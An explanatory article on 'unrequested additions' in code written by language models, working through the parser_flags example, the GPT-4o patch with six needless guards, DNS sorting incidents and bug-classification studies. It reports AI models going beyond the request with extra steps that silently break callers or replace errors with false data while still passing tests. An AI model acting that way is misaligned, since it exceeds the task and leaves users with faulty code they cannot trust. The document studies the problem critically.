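# Unrequested features in code written by language models

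## What is an unrequested feature in generated code?

An unrequested feature is something a language model adds to a program without being asked. For example, the model may sort a list before returning it, turn a number into text, or catch an error that would otherwise have stopped the program. Many of these additions are harmless and some are welcome, but others change what the code returns and break other code that relied on the old result. A more exact term is "unrequested addition", which means behaviour or code that the specification neither asks for nor implies.

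The specification is everything that determines what the code must do. In the simplest setting, the model is given a function's signature and docstring and writes the lines beneath them. A function is a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result. The signature is the line that gives its name and inputs, and the docstring is a short description in words at the top of the function. Coding assistants in text editors usually add some of the surrounding code to the prompt. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, can open that code itself. Tests are also part of the specification because they determine which outputs are correct, but the model often has no access to them.

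*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the surrounding code matters. In the 100 most popular Python projects and the 100 most popular Java projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 70% of functions depend on something beyond the language's built-in functions and standard library. The benchmark takes functions from real projects, has a model write them from scratch, and tests the results inside those projects. Even so, the prompts in the paper's experiments contained only a description, the function's name and its signature.

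A function's callers are the pieces of code that use it. Its contract is the behavior its callers can rely on: which inputs it accepts, what it returns and in what order, which errors it raises, and what else it changes. The docstring describes some of this behavior, but much of it is undocumented. If a function has returned names in the same order for years, some caller may depend on that order, even if the programmer never meant to guarantee it.

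No specification settles every point. A description that fixed the order, the spacing, the treatment of duplicates and the response to every odd input would be about as long as the program, and people write descriptions because they want something shorter. What they leave out also varies from one writer to the next. Yu and colleagues had 13 experienced engineers write new descriptions of the benchmark's functions. The Jaccard similarity between the new descriptions and the original docstrings (roughly, the share of distinct words they have in common) was 55 out of 100 for the Python functions and 27 for the Java functions. Different words can express the same content, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement. Still, the details a model has to fill in depend on which description it gets.

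### The parser_flags example

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, where they introduce it with a function called `parser_flags`. Python's standard module `argparse` lets a programmer define the flags that a user may type after a program's name on the command line, such as `--verbose`, and stores them in a parser object. A flag can have two names, usually a short one and a long one. Every parser has a help flag, named both `-h` and `--help`, unless the programmer switches it off.

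According to the docstring, the function takes such a parser and must "return its argument flags in a space-separated string". The model was Codex, an early OpenAI model that powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot at the time. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a coding agent.

Codex's function collects names from the parser's entries in a list. Its last line, `return " ".join(sorted(flags))`, sorts the list alphabetically before joining it with spaces. If a programmer adds `--verbose` and then `--all` to a parser with the automatic help flag, the function returns `--all --verbose -h`, because Python compares text character by character and a hyphen ranks before a letter. Without `sorted`, it would return `-h --verbose --all`, the order in which the parser holds the flags.

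The prompt contained no request for a sort, and Tambon and colleagues conclude that this step makes the code faulty. They add that a human developer would rarely do this. But the unsorted result is missing the flag `--help`.

### Would the code pass without the sort?

The function comes from borgmatic, an open-source backup program. Its original body is one line that joins every name of every entry with spaces, in the parser's order. For the parser above, it returns `-h --help --verbose --all`. Codex's code keeps only the first name of each flag, so its output is missing names with or without the sort.

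A unit test in borgmatic's *test_bash.py* allows an exact check. It runs the function on a dummy parser with two entries, one with the names `--foo` and `--bar`, the other with the single name `--baz`. The test passes only if the output is `--foo --bar --baz`. Assuming that `argparse` is available to the function, working through the code by hand gives these outputs:

| Names kept | With the sort | Without the sort |
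|---|---|---|
| First name of each flag (Codex's version) | `--baz --foo` | `--foo --baz` |
| Every name | `--bar --baz --foo` | `--foo --bar --baz` |

Only the version that keeps every name and leaves out the sort passes the test. The sort and the missing names are each enough to make the code fail, so the diagnosis by Tambon and colleagues is about half right.

The middle of the function has a worse problem. Many command-line programs have subcommands, words such as `list` or `create` that select what the program does and have their own flags. For each subcommand, Codex's code adds the name to the list of flags, calls itself on the subcommand's parser, and adds the result with `flags += parser_flags(subparser)`. But the function returns a string, and Python's `+=` adds a string to a list one character at a time. Suppose a parser has no help flag and contains only the subcommand `list`,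 whose only flag is `--json`. Codex's code returns `- - j list n o s`. Without the sort it would return `list - - j s o n`, which is also wrong. The original function returns an empty string here, since the outer parser has no flags of its own.

These are not exotic inputs. In the real parser of borgmatic, `-c` is also `--config`, `-n` is also `--dry-run`, and there are sixteen subcommands.

Codex's code refers to `argparse`, which borgmatic's module does not import. Pasted into that file, the function would stop with an error at the parser's first entry, before any sorting, unless the benchmark's set-up supplied the import. The benchmark may also have used a different test from borgmatic's, because Yu and colleagues added tests by hand where a project's own tests did not exercise parts of a function. If a test had one name per flag and no subcommands, such as `--verbose` followed by `--all`,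 the order would be the only thing that Codex's code got wrong. Tambon and colleagues would be entirely right about such a test, but they are not entirely right about borgmatic's own test and parser.

The caller of `parser_flags` builds a script that lets users complete a flag with the Tab key. Users would never notice that Codex sorted the flags, because the script passes them as a word list to Bash, the command-line shell, which by default sorts the candidates before showing them. The tests that borgmatic's developers wrote when they first added the function would not have detected the sort either, since they only checked that the script was generated and ran without error.

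Later the developers made the script compare its full text with the text that the installed program generates and print an upgrade notice if the two differ. Adding a sort would now trigger that notice for anyone with an older script, and it would also fail the exact test. But the docstring in later versions of borgmatic is unchanged, so it doesn't mention these added requirements.

### Four cases

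So whether an added step counts as unrequested depends on how much of the specification one takes into account. It also depends on the kind of step, and there are four cases to distinguish.

Sometimes the specification leaves open a choice that the model has to make, and making that choice does not add a feature. For example, a function that returns several flags in one string must put them in some order. A test may nevertheless accept only one of the permissible answers. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes such a case, in which Google's model Gemini was given a task from the web framework Django to pass Python's `-X` options on to a new process. Gemini's patch (the set of changes submitted to a codebase) wrote the option and its value as separate items. The patch failed because the test accepted only the combined form, `-Xutf8`,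 although Python treats the two alike. This should not count as an unrequested addition, since the option had to take one form or the other.

A specification can also imply requirements without stating them. One docstring in the 2024 study describes a function that checks whether a host, identified by name or IP address, is the local machine. Codex's answer accepts `::1`, the address a machine uses for itself under the newer internet protocol, IPv6. The project's own solution, which serves as the reference, omits that address, so `::1` looks like an extra feature even though the docstring's description covers it. Codex's answer fails for a different reason, which is that it omits the machine's own network name. A difference from the reference solution is therefore poor evidence on its own that a feature was unrequested.

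Some additions change nothing that a caller can observe. CodeGen, another model in the study, wrote a condition that checks whether a log file exists and then does the same thing in either case. The condition gives maintainers more code to read but doesn't change the log. Whether a change is observable depends on the observer. Codex's sort makes no difference to a user pressing Tab, but it determines whether the unit test passes.

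Additions that change behaviour matter most to callers. Tambon and colleagues use the label Non-Prompted Consideration (NPC) for statements that are unrelated to the task in the prompt and lead to errors, so it excludes harmless additions. Codex's treatment of subcommands seems a clearer example than the sort they chose, because a reader can see without a test that the code does too much. The docstring is about one parser's flags. Subcommand names are not flags, and borgmatic's caller collects them separately.

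The sort is harder to classify. The docstring alone permits alphabetical order, although the plain loop already produced an order and sorting was an extra step. The test and the caller should also count as part of the specification, and once they do, the sort is an addition that changes behaviour. But Codex's prompt contained neither of them, so it is fair to call the sort a fault in the code but a stretch to call it a failure to follow the request.

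### Misread requests and missing functions

Two other kinds of error can resemble an unrequested feature. An unrequested feature is added to the requested work, so if nothing else is wrong, deleting it leaves a correct program. The categories are hard to separate in practice, and Tambon and colleagues gave more than a third of their samples two or more labels.

With a misread request, there is no surplus code to delete. One task in the study was to write a number using a given alphabet, so that 2, with an alphabet of 0 and 1, becomes `10`. PanGu-Coder, an open-source model, produced a single line, all of which does a different job from the one in the docstring. It uses the number as a position in the alphabet and returns the character there. This happens to give the right answer for 1, but 2 gives an error, because Python counts positions from zero and an alphabet of two characters has no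 position 2.

A call to a function that does not exist is a sign of missing code, not an unrequested feature. For a task that turns file paths into search patterns, Codex wrote one line that applies `find_path_to_glob` to every path, but that function was never defined. The docstring described this conversion, but the code to perform it is missing. PanGu-Coder made a related error on `parser_flags` by reading a `flags` attribute that parser objects do not have. Python stops with an error when it reaches either line, whereas a sorted string of flags looks like a correct answer.

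## How can one added step break code elsewhere?

An added step breaks other code when it changes something observable that a caller depended on. Usually the dependence is undocumented and untested, so the program keeps running after the change. The fault appears where someone uses the result, which may be in another file or in another company's equipment.

Suppose a function returns the names of three students in the order they enrolled: Zoe, Adam, Mia. A caller in another file holds their exam scores in the same order (91, 55, 70) and pairs the two lists by position. A programmer asks a model to make the function skip blank names. The new version does that but also sorts the names alphabetically.

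| Student | Real score | Score after the sort |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe | 91 | 70 |
| Adam | 55 | 91 |
| Mia | 70 | 55 |

All three students now have another student's score. There are still three names and three scores, all of the right type, and the class average is still 72. A test that checks whether the function returns all three names passes. If Adam's teacher complains about the 91, a programmer will probably look first at the code that handles scores, which is correct.

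Order can also matter within a single list. Many firewalls read their rules from the top and apply the first one that matches. If `deny 10.0.0.5` is above `allow 10.0.0.0/8`, the firewall blocks 10.0.0.5, even though the lower rule allows every address that begins with 10. Sorting the list alphabetically puts "allow" before "deny" and lets the blocked machine in, without changing the text of either rule. This fault is harder to notice than the wrong scores, because a connection that should have failed now works and nobody has a reason to complain.

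### Other ways a sort does damage

Lists are often ordered by time or importance, and callers may rely on that order. If a function returns log entries newest first, a caller can take the first item as the latest. If a model adds an alphabetical sort, the caller instead gets whichever entry comes first in the alphabet. The same sort can break code that expects search results in order of relevance or a queue with urgent jobs at the front. The caller can restore the original order only if the items include the values that determined it, such as dates or priorities.

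Sorting numbers stored as text causes a different problem, because Python compares text character by character and puts "10" before "9". A program that sorts version numbers this way and takes the last one as the newest will choose 3.9 over 3.10. The error appears only once version 3.10 comes out, which may be years after the sort was written.

A sort can also fail. `sorted([3, None, 1])` raises an error because Python doesn't define an order between numbers and `None`, its marker for a missing value. If a sort is added to a function that used to pass such lists along unchanged, the function crashes on them but still runs on lists without missing values.

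In Python, `sorted(names)` makes a new sorted list, whereas `names.sort()` rearranges the existing one. If a function calls `names.sort()` on a list it received from its caller, the caller's list changes too, even if the caller ignores what the function returns. Adding that call to a function meant only to count names could therefore match names with the wrong scores if the caller keeps the scores in a separate list in the same order.

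Some inputs are streams that produce items on demand, such as the lines of a large file or the readings of a sensor. A sort has to read the whole stream before it can return the first item. If the stream is endless, the function never returns, and the computer's memory fills up. If the stream ends, the sort uses it up, so a caller that takes a few items and later tries to read the rest from the stream gets nothing. Python raises no error, because a loop over an exhausted stream runs zero times.

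An added sort takes time even when every result stays correct. Sorting a million items in random order takes roughly 20 million comparisons. That hardly matters if it happens once, but a web service that calls the function for every request repeats that work each time.

### Two incidents in the domain name system

Two well-documented incidents involve the same function, `getaddrinfo`, which is part of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It looks up the numerical addresses for a name such as example.com in the Domain Name System (DNS). A busy site has several servers, each with its own address, and name servers rotate the order of those addresses from one answer to the next. Programs normally start with the first address, so the rotation spreads visitors across the servers.

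The older lookup function, `gethostbyname`, passed the addresses on in the order they arrived. `getaddrinfo` sorts them according to RFC 3484, a proposed internet standard that prefers the address sharing the longest run of initial bits with the address of the user's own machine. Ian Jackson reported in *Re: glibc's getaddrinfo() sort order* (2007) that this caused failures at Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux. As programs moved to the new function, rotating the order of the addresses no longer had an effect, and Debian's own servers broke under very uneven load.

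*Remove Rule 9 sorting from getaddrinfo* (Weimer, 2019) illustrates this with three addresses: 192.0.2.129, 192.0.2.192 and 192.0.2.193. A user's machine at 192.0.2.130 would share the first 30 of its 32 bits with the first address and only 25 with each of the others. Under the rule, it would always try 192.0.2.129 first, even if the name server rotated the order of its answers. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, recorded the same skew on its Linux machines. Weimer asked for the sort to be removed more than eleven years after Jackson's message.

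A published document called for this sort, so it was not an unrequested addition. Jackson complained that the document was written without regard for the rotation. The servers would have failed in the same way if a programmer had added the sort without being asked.

In January 2026, a change to Cloudflare's public DNS service, 1.1.1.1, broke `getaddrinfo`, one of its callers. *What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's engineers rewrote a few lines of the service to save memory. When a queried name is an alias for another name, the answer contains alias records as well as the final address. The old code put the alias records first, but the new code sometimes put them last.

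glibc's `getaddrinfo` goes through an answer once, from top to bottom, looking for records that belong to the name in the query. When the address came first, the function skipped it, because it belonged to a name that no alias had yet introduced. It then read the alias, looked for the new name, and reached the end of the answer without finding it. To the user, the site did not exist. Three models of Cisco network switches fared worse and restarted over and over. Most DNS software had no trouble, since it can search the whole answer for the next name.

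Cloudflare's engineers made the change on 2 December 2025 and released it to a test environment on 10 December. The worldwide release began late on 7 January, and the company declared an incident about eighteen and a half hours later. The 1987 DNS standard mentions that alias records may come before the answer, but it does not explicitly require that order. The engineers had originally followed it but had never written a test for it because the wording was ambiguous. After the incident, they restored the old order. They still read the standard as not requiring it, and they proposed a new standard that would.

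### Conversions, checks and caught errors

Additions unrelated to order can break callers in the same way. Converting a customer number to an integer turns "00742" into 742, so a caller that looks up the customer by the original text finds no match. Trimming the spaces from a line of Python removes the indentation that determines whether the line belongs inside a loop. Removing duplicates from a list of payments of 20, 20 and 5 reduces the total from 45 to 25.

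*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 real regressions from open-source Java and Python projects. A regression is a bug in which a code change breaks a feature that used to work. Several of these regressions began with one small added step. Human developers made the changes, so they don't show how often models do the same, but a step added by a model can break code in the same way.

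In jsoup, a library that parses web pages and XML documents, a developer added a step that converted the name in a closing tag to lower case before looking for the matching opening tag. XML is case-sensitive, so an opening tag stored as `FOO` no longer matched its closing tag, which was now `foo`. The element never closed, and the parser built the wrong document tree.

The percent sign has a special meaning on the Windows command line. In Overthere, a library that runs commands on remote machines, a developer changed one method (a function that belongs to a larger unit of code) to escape the sign by doubling it. Another method, which nobody changed, still reported the percent sign as a character for callers to escape. Callers therefore escaped it a second time, and the commands came out wrong. The developers fixed the problem in the unchanged method, which had been correct until the other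 one changed.

Ho and colleagues classify 50 of the 200 regressions as changes that introduce a bug in code that nobody edited. In 139, the bug is in the edited code. Bugs in unedited code do seem harder to repair. When the study's models had no information about the change that had caused each bug, at least one of them repaired 25 of the 112 Java bugs in edited code, compared with 3 of the 32 in unedited code. The difference is in the expected direction, but three repairs is a small number to draw conclusions from.

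Added validation can break callers by rejecting data that used to be valid. The library cron-utils reads timetables for the job scheduler Quartz. Quartz allows a range of seconds from 20 to 10, which means 20 to 59 followed by 0 to 10. While fixing a problem with years, a developer added a strict range check to the year, seconds, minutes, hours and days of the month. The check rejected every range that wrapped around. The correct fix keeps the check on the year and removes it from the other four fields.

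None of the models in the study managed that repair. A few of their patches removed the strict check, but all of these also lowered some nearby upper limits, from 32 to 31 and from 13 to 12. This caused new failures, because Quartz needs the higher limits so that a job can repeat at an interval as long as the whole field. The mistake is easy to make, since a month has at most 31 days and a year has 12 months.

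A guard, which is a check that skips an operation when some condition fails, can make data disappear without an error. To prevent certain read errors, a developer made Zip4j, a library that reads ZIP archives, skip any entry whose header gives a compressed size of zero. In the ZIP format, a zero there can also mean that the real size comes after the data. With the guard in place, the library read only one of the six entries in a test archive.

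A function can also override a choice that belongs to its caller. In Apache Commons IO, a file-handling library, a developer changed `copyFile` to add an option to the list its caller passed in. When given a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file, the method had always copied the file it pointed to, but after the change it copied the link itself. A backup program that used this method would have saved the link without the data.

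Added code that catches errors deserves special suspicion, because the calling code often relies on an error to trigger a different action. Suppose a function fetches an exchange rate, and its caller holds back the invoice whenever the fetch fails. A model adds a block that catches the failure and returns a rate of 1.0. The caller no longer holds back the invoice, and a bill for 100 dollars goes out as a bill for 100 yen. Returning an empty list when a search fails is harder to notice and perhaps worse, since the caller cannot distinguish a failed search from one with no results.

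Even a printed message that seems harmless can break another program, because on many systems one program takes another's printed output as its input. If the first program is supposed to print JSON, a standard text format for data, and a model adds "Processing complete!" at the end, the output is no longer valid JSON. The second program then stops with a parsing error, even though its own code is correct.

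### Hyrum's law

Engineers at Google call the general pattern Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright. The book *Software Engineering at Google* states that once an interface (any part of a program that other code can use) has enough users, its contract no longer matters: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

The book's example is the hash table, a structure that stores items for fast lookup and normally doesn't guarantee their order. Java's documentation says the order may change, but in practice it stayed the same for years at a time, and programmers wrote code and tests that worked only in that order, mostly without noticing. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), an engineer's account of upgrading Java at a large company, estimates that such a company may have thousands of places where code depends on the order. When a new Java version changed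 it, the makers of JUnit, a popular tool for running tests, gave up on persuading everyone to repair their tests and guaranteed the old order in JUnit.

The law is a rule of thumb drawn from experience, and nobody has measured how often it holds. It also depends on the number of users. A private function with one caller may have no hidden dependants, and according to Google's book, relying on hash order does no harm in a short-lived program whose surroundings never change. But for a low-level function in a large codebase, the law is a good reason to assume that somebody will notice an added sort.

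Removing an unrequested sort can also break code. Once the sort is in place, new callers see alphabetical output and start to rely on it, so deleting the sort a year later breaks them. This happened to users of the MySQL database. Up to version 5.7, a GROUP BY query, which gathers rows into groups, returned the groups in sorted order even without a request for sorting. Version 8.0 dropped that behaviour, as MySQL's *removal of implicit and explicit sorting for group by* explains. Jeon (2019), in *In mysql 8.0, result set of "group by" query is not sorted*, reported the change as a bug and suggested sorting the results. MySQL's staff replied that the change was intentional and that the manual warned of different results for queries that had relied on the old order.

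Up to version 3.7, Python's XML library wrote an element's attributes in alphabetical order, a sort that caused trouble both while it was there and after it was removed. Most programs have no reason to care about the order, but one user had to show a security clearance level as the first attribute, and the sort interfered with this. According to a comment in the discussion *Is XML serialization output guaranteed to be bytewise identical forever?* (Pitrou, 2019), the developers found only a makeshift workaround. In the same discussion, Delaney described a program that could read a file with its attributes in one order but not the other.

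When the developers removed the sorting of XML attributes from Python 3.8, other people's tests began to fail. In *ElementTree not preserving attribute order*, Batchelder (2018) reported that the tests for coverage.py, a tool that measures how much of a program its tests exercise, compared its XML reports with saved files in which the attributes were still sorted. Raymond Hettinger, another Python developer, knew of at least two important users with such tests and suspected that there were more. In a message that Smith (2019) quotes in the same discussion, Hettinger called the tests wrong in theory but admitted that comparing the output was the simplest and most obvious way to write one.

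Hettinger's list of remedies shows how hard an old sort can be to remove. Python could restore it and keep it forever, add a sorting option to every function that writes XML, supply a new tool that puts XML into a standard form, or persuade other projects to rewrite their tests one by one. The developers left the sort out, and Behnel (2019), in *bpo-34160*, added an explanation of attribute order to the documentation. They would not have faced this choice if the library had never sorted attributes, and an unrequested sort is easiest to remove before anyone else uses the function.

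Code can come to depend even on random order. Some languages deliberately shuffle the order of entries in hash tables so that nobody can rely on it, but Google's book mentions code that uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers. Adding a sort would break that code too.

### RegressionBug-101: six guards where one was needed

People made all the real changes described so far, except for the lowered limits in cron-utils. RegressionBug-101, another case that Ho and colleagues collected, is a clear example of a model's additions doing similar damage.

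The method decodes binary messages from a device and produces position records. Each read takes the next few bytes of the message and moves a marker forward, so a read starts in the wrong place if an earlier one took too many or too few bytes. For one kind of message, the method reads one byte for the type of status, four for the device's time and then two for the status itself. The bug was that it tried to read the status even if the message had already ended. The developers fixed this by adding one check, just before that last read, that at least two bytes remain.

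GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, added six guards around four separate reads. Three of them were merely unnecessary, because the bytes they check for are present in every valid message. The guard around the device's time was harmful. If only three bytes are left when the method reaches the time, which is too few, the guard skips the read and the marker stays where it was. Three bytes are enough to pass the next guard, which checks for a status, so the method reads the first two bytes of the time as a status and produces a wrong position record.

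The developers' version would presumably have stopped with an error when it tried to read four bytes out of three. The model's version replaces that error with false data, much as the invented exchange rate did. The dependent code was only a few lines below the addition, in the same method, but the model's version still passed the whole test suite because no test contained a message cut off at that point.

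GPT-4o could see the change that had originally caused each bug, and it received feedback from failing tests over several rounds. With this help, it produced patches that passed the tests for 107 of the 200 bugs, and 39 of those patches were correct. Two members of the team read a sample of 59 failures and gave each one a label. They labelled 7 of them (11.86%) as over-repair, meaning that the model changed far more than the bug required. The most common label, given to 26 failures, was a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

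The 11.86% figure is a share of failed repairs, not the share of all repairs that contain unrequested additions. It excludes correct patches with surplus changes, such as one in which GPT-4o, without information about the original change, fixed a bug in the JSON library fastjson but also edited similar-looking code unrelated to the bug. Over-repair also includes deleting or restructuring correct code, so the figure is not limited to additions.

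## How was the problem first identified, and how common was it?

Tambon and colleagues identified unrequested additions as a category of error while studying what kinds of mistakes models make on real programming tasks. They collected failed attempts and sorted them without a prepared list of categories. In about 12% of the failed functions in their sample, they attributed an error to an unrequested addition.

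The 6,900 attempts came with the CoderEval benchmark. CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex had each written ten versions of each of its 230 Python functions from the docstring. An attempt failed if it crashed or its output differed from the expected output.

Tambon and colleagues kept only functions that need nothing beyond Python, its standard library and public packages such as NumPy. They excluded functions that rely on other code in the same project because even a human programmer would struggle to write those from a docstring alone. That left 1,997 failed attempts, from which they sampled 333, balanced across the three models. A sample of that size is enough to estimate a share to within about five percentage points.

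Two doctoral students independently read each of the 333 attempts and wrote their own labels for whatever was wrong with it. They agreed on 258 attempts before any discussion, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. A pilot round of 33 attempts produced eight categories, and six rounds of 50 followed. The first of those six added a category for attributes that do not exist, and the second added Non-Prompted Consideration (NPC). The last four rounds added no new categories, so the final list has ten.

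The NPC category appeared surprisingly late for such a common problem. At the final rate of 12%, about ten of the first 83 attempts should have contained an NPC, and the chance of drawing none at random is far below one in a thousand. The students had almost certainly seen such additions already and put them in other categories. They relabelled earlier attempts whenever they added a category, which should have corrected the count, but the delay suggests that NPC is hard to distinguish from similar categories.

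### Shares of labels and shares of functions

The published figure of 8.15% for NPC must be a share of labels, although the paper describes it as a share of the code examples. The figures for the ten categories add up to 100%, whereas shares of the code examples would add up to about 147%, because many examples had more than one label.

The percentages are consistent with 40 NPC labels out of 491. If no attempt received the same label twice, 40 of the 333 attempts contained an NPC, which gives the 12%. Allowing only for sampling error, the share among all 1,997 failures is likely between 9% and 15%.

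| Model | NPC labels | Share of the model's labels | Share of its failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 13 of 197 | 6.60% | about 12% |
| PanGu-Coder | 9 of 141 | 6.38% | about 8% |
| Codex | 18 of 153 | 11.76% | about 16% |
| All three | 40 of 491 | 8.15% | about 12% |

The counts in the table are the whole numbers that reproduce the published percentages, and the last column assumes 111 attempts per model. NPC makes up a similar share of labels for CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, but its shares of attempts differ more because CodeGen's failures had more faults and so received more labels. NPC was the seventh most common of the ten patterns overall, but the third most common for Codex, after missed corner cases and misread prompts.

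The numbers are too small to establish that Codex, the strongest of the three models, was also the most likely to add unrequested features. If all three models were equally likely to do so, a gap this wide between Codex and the other two would still appear roughly one time in ten.

Comparing the share of each model's failures caused by unrequested additions can also mislead. Suppose two models each spoil 5 functions out of 100 with an unrequested step. If one model fails on 30 functions in total and the other on 60, additions account for 17% of the first model's failures and 8% of the second's. The first model's share is twice as high because it has fewer failures overall, even though additions spoil the same number of functions in both models.

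The ranking also depends on what counts as an addition. Tambon and colleagues put redundant conditions and unnecessary type conversions in a separate category called Silly Mistake, which includes CodeGen's pointless check for a log file. This category received 47 labels, 29 of them for CodeGen. Combining the two categories gives CodeGen 42 labels, Codex 30 and PanGu-Coder 15, so Codex no longer comes first. These totals are rough because some attempts may have both labels.

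The study also compared functions by how much outside code they need. NPC made up 9.50% of the labels for functions that use only Python's built-in features, 8.11% for those that use the standard library, and 4.71% for those that use public packages. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a decreasing trend, but it probably means nothing, because the percentages correspond to only 21, 15 and 4 labels. At the overall rate, the last group would have had about seven, just three more than it did.

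### What 34 programmers and researchers reported

Tambon and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 382 addresses to find out whether people who use these models recognised the ten patterns. They took 200 addresses from GitHub projects that contain generated code and 182 from research papers on code generation. They also posted the questionnaire on two Reddit forums. Of the 34 people who answered, 20 were students and only 9 worked in industry. Since 31 of them used ChatGPT, their answers mostly describe a different model from the three in the study.

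For each pattern, respondents read a description and an example, which for NPC was the `parser_flags` function. They then rated the pattern from 1 to 5. The percentages in the paper's appendix correspond to these numbers of people:

| Rating of NPC | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they met it (never to always) | 6 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 2.68 |
| Diagnosis (easy to hard) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2.59 |
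| Complexity (trivial to complex) | 6 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.59 |

So 28 of the 34 had met unrequested additions at least occasionally. By average frequency, NPC again came seventh out of ten.

Tambon and colleagues name NPC as one of three patterns that are not easy to diagnose, along with missed corner cases and misread prompts. It was the second hardest, with an average difficulty score of 2.59, compared with 3.35 for missed corner cases. Respondents disagreed widely, with almost equal numbers choosing 1, 2, 3 and 4, perhaps because they had different kinds of addition in mind. A sort added in the last line is fairly easy to spot, but one respondent had seen difficult cases where the unrequested behaviour was in the middle of the code.

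The complexity ratings give only weak support to the claim that human developers rarely make this kind of mistake. A rating of 1 meant a trivial error that a programmer with decent knowledge would not make. Syntax errors and silly mistakes got very low scores, but NPC had the third-highest score of the ten.

One respondent who compared tools said that Copilot, which works inside a text editor, had "more of a tendency to recommend code that I don't need" than ChatGPT or Google's Bard in a browser. This fits the result for Codex, the model behind Copilot, but it is one person's impression. Copilot also offers suggestions as a programmer types, without being asked, so some of the unneeded code may have been unwanted suggestions rather than extra steps in a requested function.

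Tambon and colleagues also compared how often respondents encountered each pattern with how often it occurred in the sample. The rank correlation was 0.47 for Codex, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and slightly negative for CodeGen. They call the Codex result a medium correlation and take it as a sign that their sample is representative, but with only ten patterns to rank, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

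### Limits of the 12% figure

The most serious limit is that the sample contained only failing code. If a model's code sorts every list it returns, the sorting is counted only where a test checks the order. Additions that passed the tests were not counted, including any that would have broken a caller the tests did not cover. The 12% is therefore the share of failures that contained an addition. The overall rate of additions cannot be estimated from this sample and could have been much higher.

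The figure may also overstate how often NPCs caused the failures it counts. An attempt with an NPC label could have failed for another reason. For example, Codex's `parser_flags` would have failed borgmatic's own test even without the sort. The students relied on reading the code, but deleting the suspected step and rerunning the tests would have been a stronger check.

Deciding whether a step was unrequested also requires judging what the docstring requested, and some of CoderEval's docstrings are misleading. The one for a function called `force_string` contains a stray line break and reads like a request to turn text into bytes, the raw form in which computers store it. The project's own function turns bytes into text. Models that followed the apparent request failed, and up to 72% of the labels for this function were for missed corner cases. Some of the steps with an NPC label may likewise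 have been reasonable guesses at an unclear request.

Tambon and colleagues also did not label any code written by people, so they had no human rate to compare with the 12%. Their statement that a human developer would rarely add such a step is an opinion, though the survey gives it slight support. But the developers of jsoup and Zip4j did break working code by adding one extra step.

Finally, the models are long out of date. The largest version of CodeGen had 16.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Codex up to 12 billion, and PanGu-Coder up to 2.6 billion. PanGu-Coder could read at most 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, which is a few pages of text. None of the three could open the surrounding files or run a test. Their rate can't be applied to current coding agents, and it isn't obvious whether it would be too high or too low.

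Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, tested six models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. CodeGen solved 32.9% of them and GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 89.0%. The models were already dated when the study came out in March 2024.

### Later classifications of bugs

The main classifications in later studies have no real equivalent of this category, so they don't provide a direct update to the figure. Their nearest categories cover much more than additions.

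Wang and colleagues analysed 557 incorrect solutions and classed some as Garbage Code, which they define as unnecessary or irrelevant code that doesn't contribute to the intended functionality. Their examples are very different from NPC, although the definition sounds similar. One is a function that contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. Others consist entirely of comments or take a completely wrong approach to the exercise. In most of these cases, deleting the unnecessary code would not leave a correct program.

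Garbage Code made up between 27% and 40% of each model's errors, mostly because the category includes wrong approaches. Its closest subcategory to unneeded code, the "meaningless code snippet", accounted for 8% to 24% of the errors of the four weaker models and none of the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These two stronger models could still have added unrequested features, because a tidy but unrequested sorting step would not count as meaningless code.

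Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, tested stronger models, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 2,268 exercises in Python and Java. None of their 17 types of mistake is specifically for unrequested additions. The closest is Minor Output Format Mismatch, which covers code that computes the right answer but returns it in the wrong form, and accounts for 8.92% of the mistakes. It would probably include an unrequested conversion to an integer, which Tambon and colleagues give as an example of NPC, but also code that leaves out a conversion the exercise asked for. Its share is close to the 8.15% for NPC only by coincidence.

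Both studies include an exercise that asks whether two words have the same characters, but they classify the same kind of error on it differently. StarCoder, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, sorted the letters of each word and compared the results. This rejects "aab" and "ab", which have the same characters in different numbers. Wang and colleagues classify the error by its location in the code, as an incorrect function name. A model in the other study made the same mistake by counting letters, and Chen and colleagues trace it to the ambiguous word "same". Both programs require the letter counts to match, which the exercise doesn't state. A third team might have called the error an NPC, although a misread request seems the better description, because deleting the sort would not leave a correct program.

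The models may also have added less because of the exercises they were given. Both studies included examples of inputs and correct outputs, whereas CoderEval's docstrings usually contain none. An example of `parser_flags` output could have shown Codex the required order and the missing names. So the lack of an NPC category in these studies is poor evidence that newer models had stopped adding things.

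*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 72 studies, including the one that introduced NPC. Its eight categories include functional bugs, syntax bugs, code style and hallucination, but none is specifically for unrequested additions. It describes functional bugs as "doing the wrong thing or not doing anything", which doesn't clearly cover code that does the right thing and then something more. An added step that changes a result would presumably still count as a functional bug. Of the 72 studies, 56 discuss functional bugs of some kind, but that figure can't be used to estimate what share of bugs are additions.

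Gao and colleagues' summary of the 2024 questionnaire lists "unconfirmed assumptions" among the bugs that are hard to diagnose. This seems to be their term for NPC, but it changes the meaning, because a model can make an unconfirmed assumption without adding anything, for example by assuming that a list is never empty. Unfamiliarity with the original can't explain the change, because Foutse Khomh is an author of both papers.

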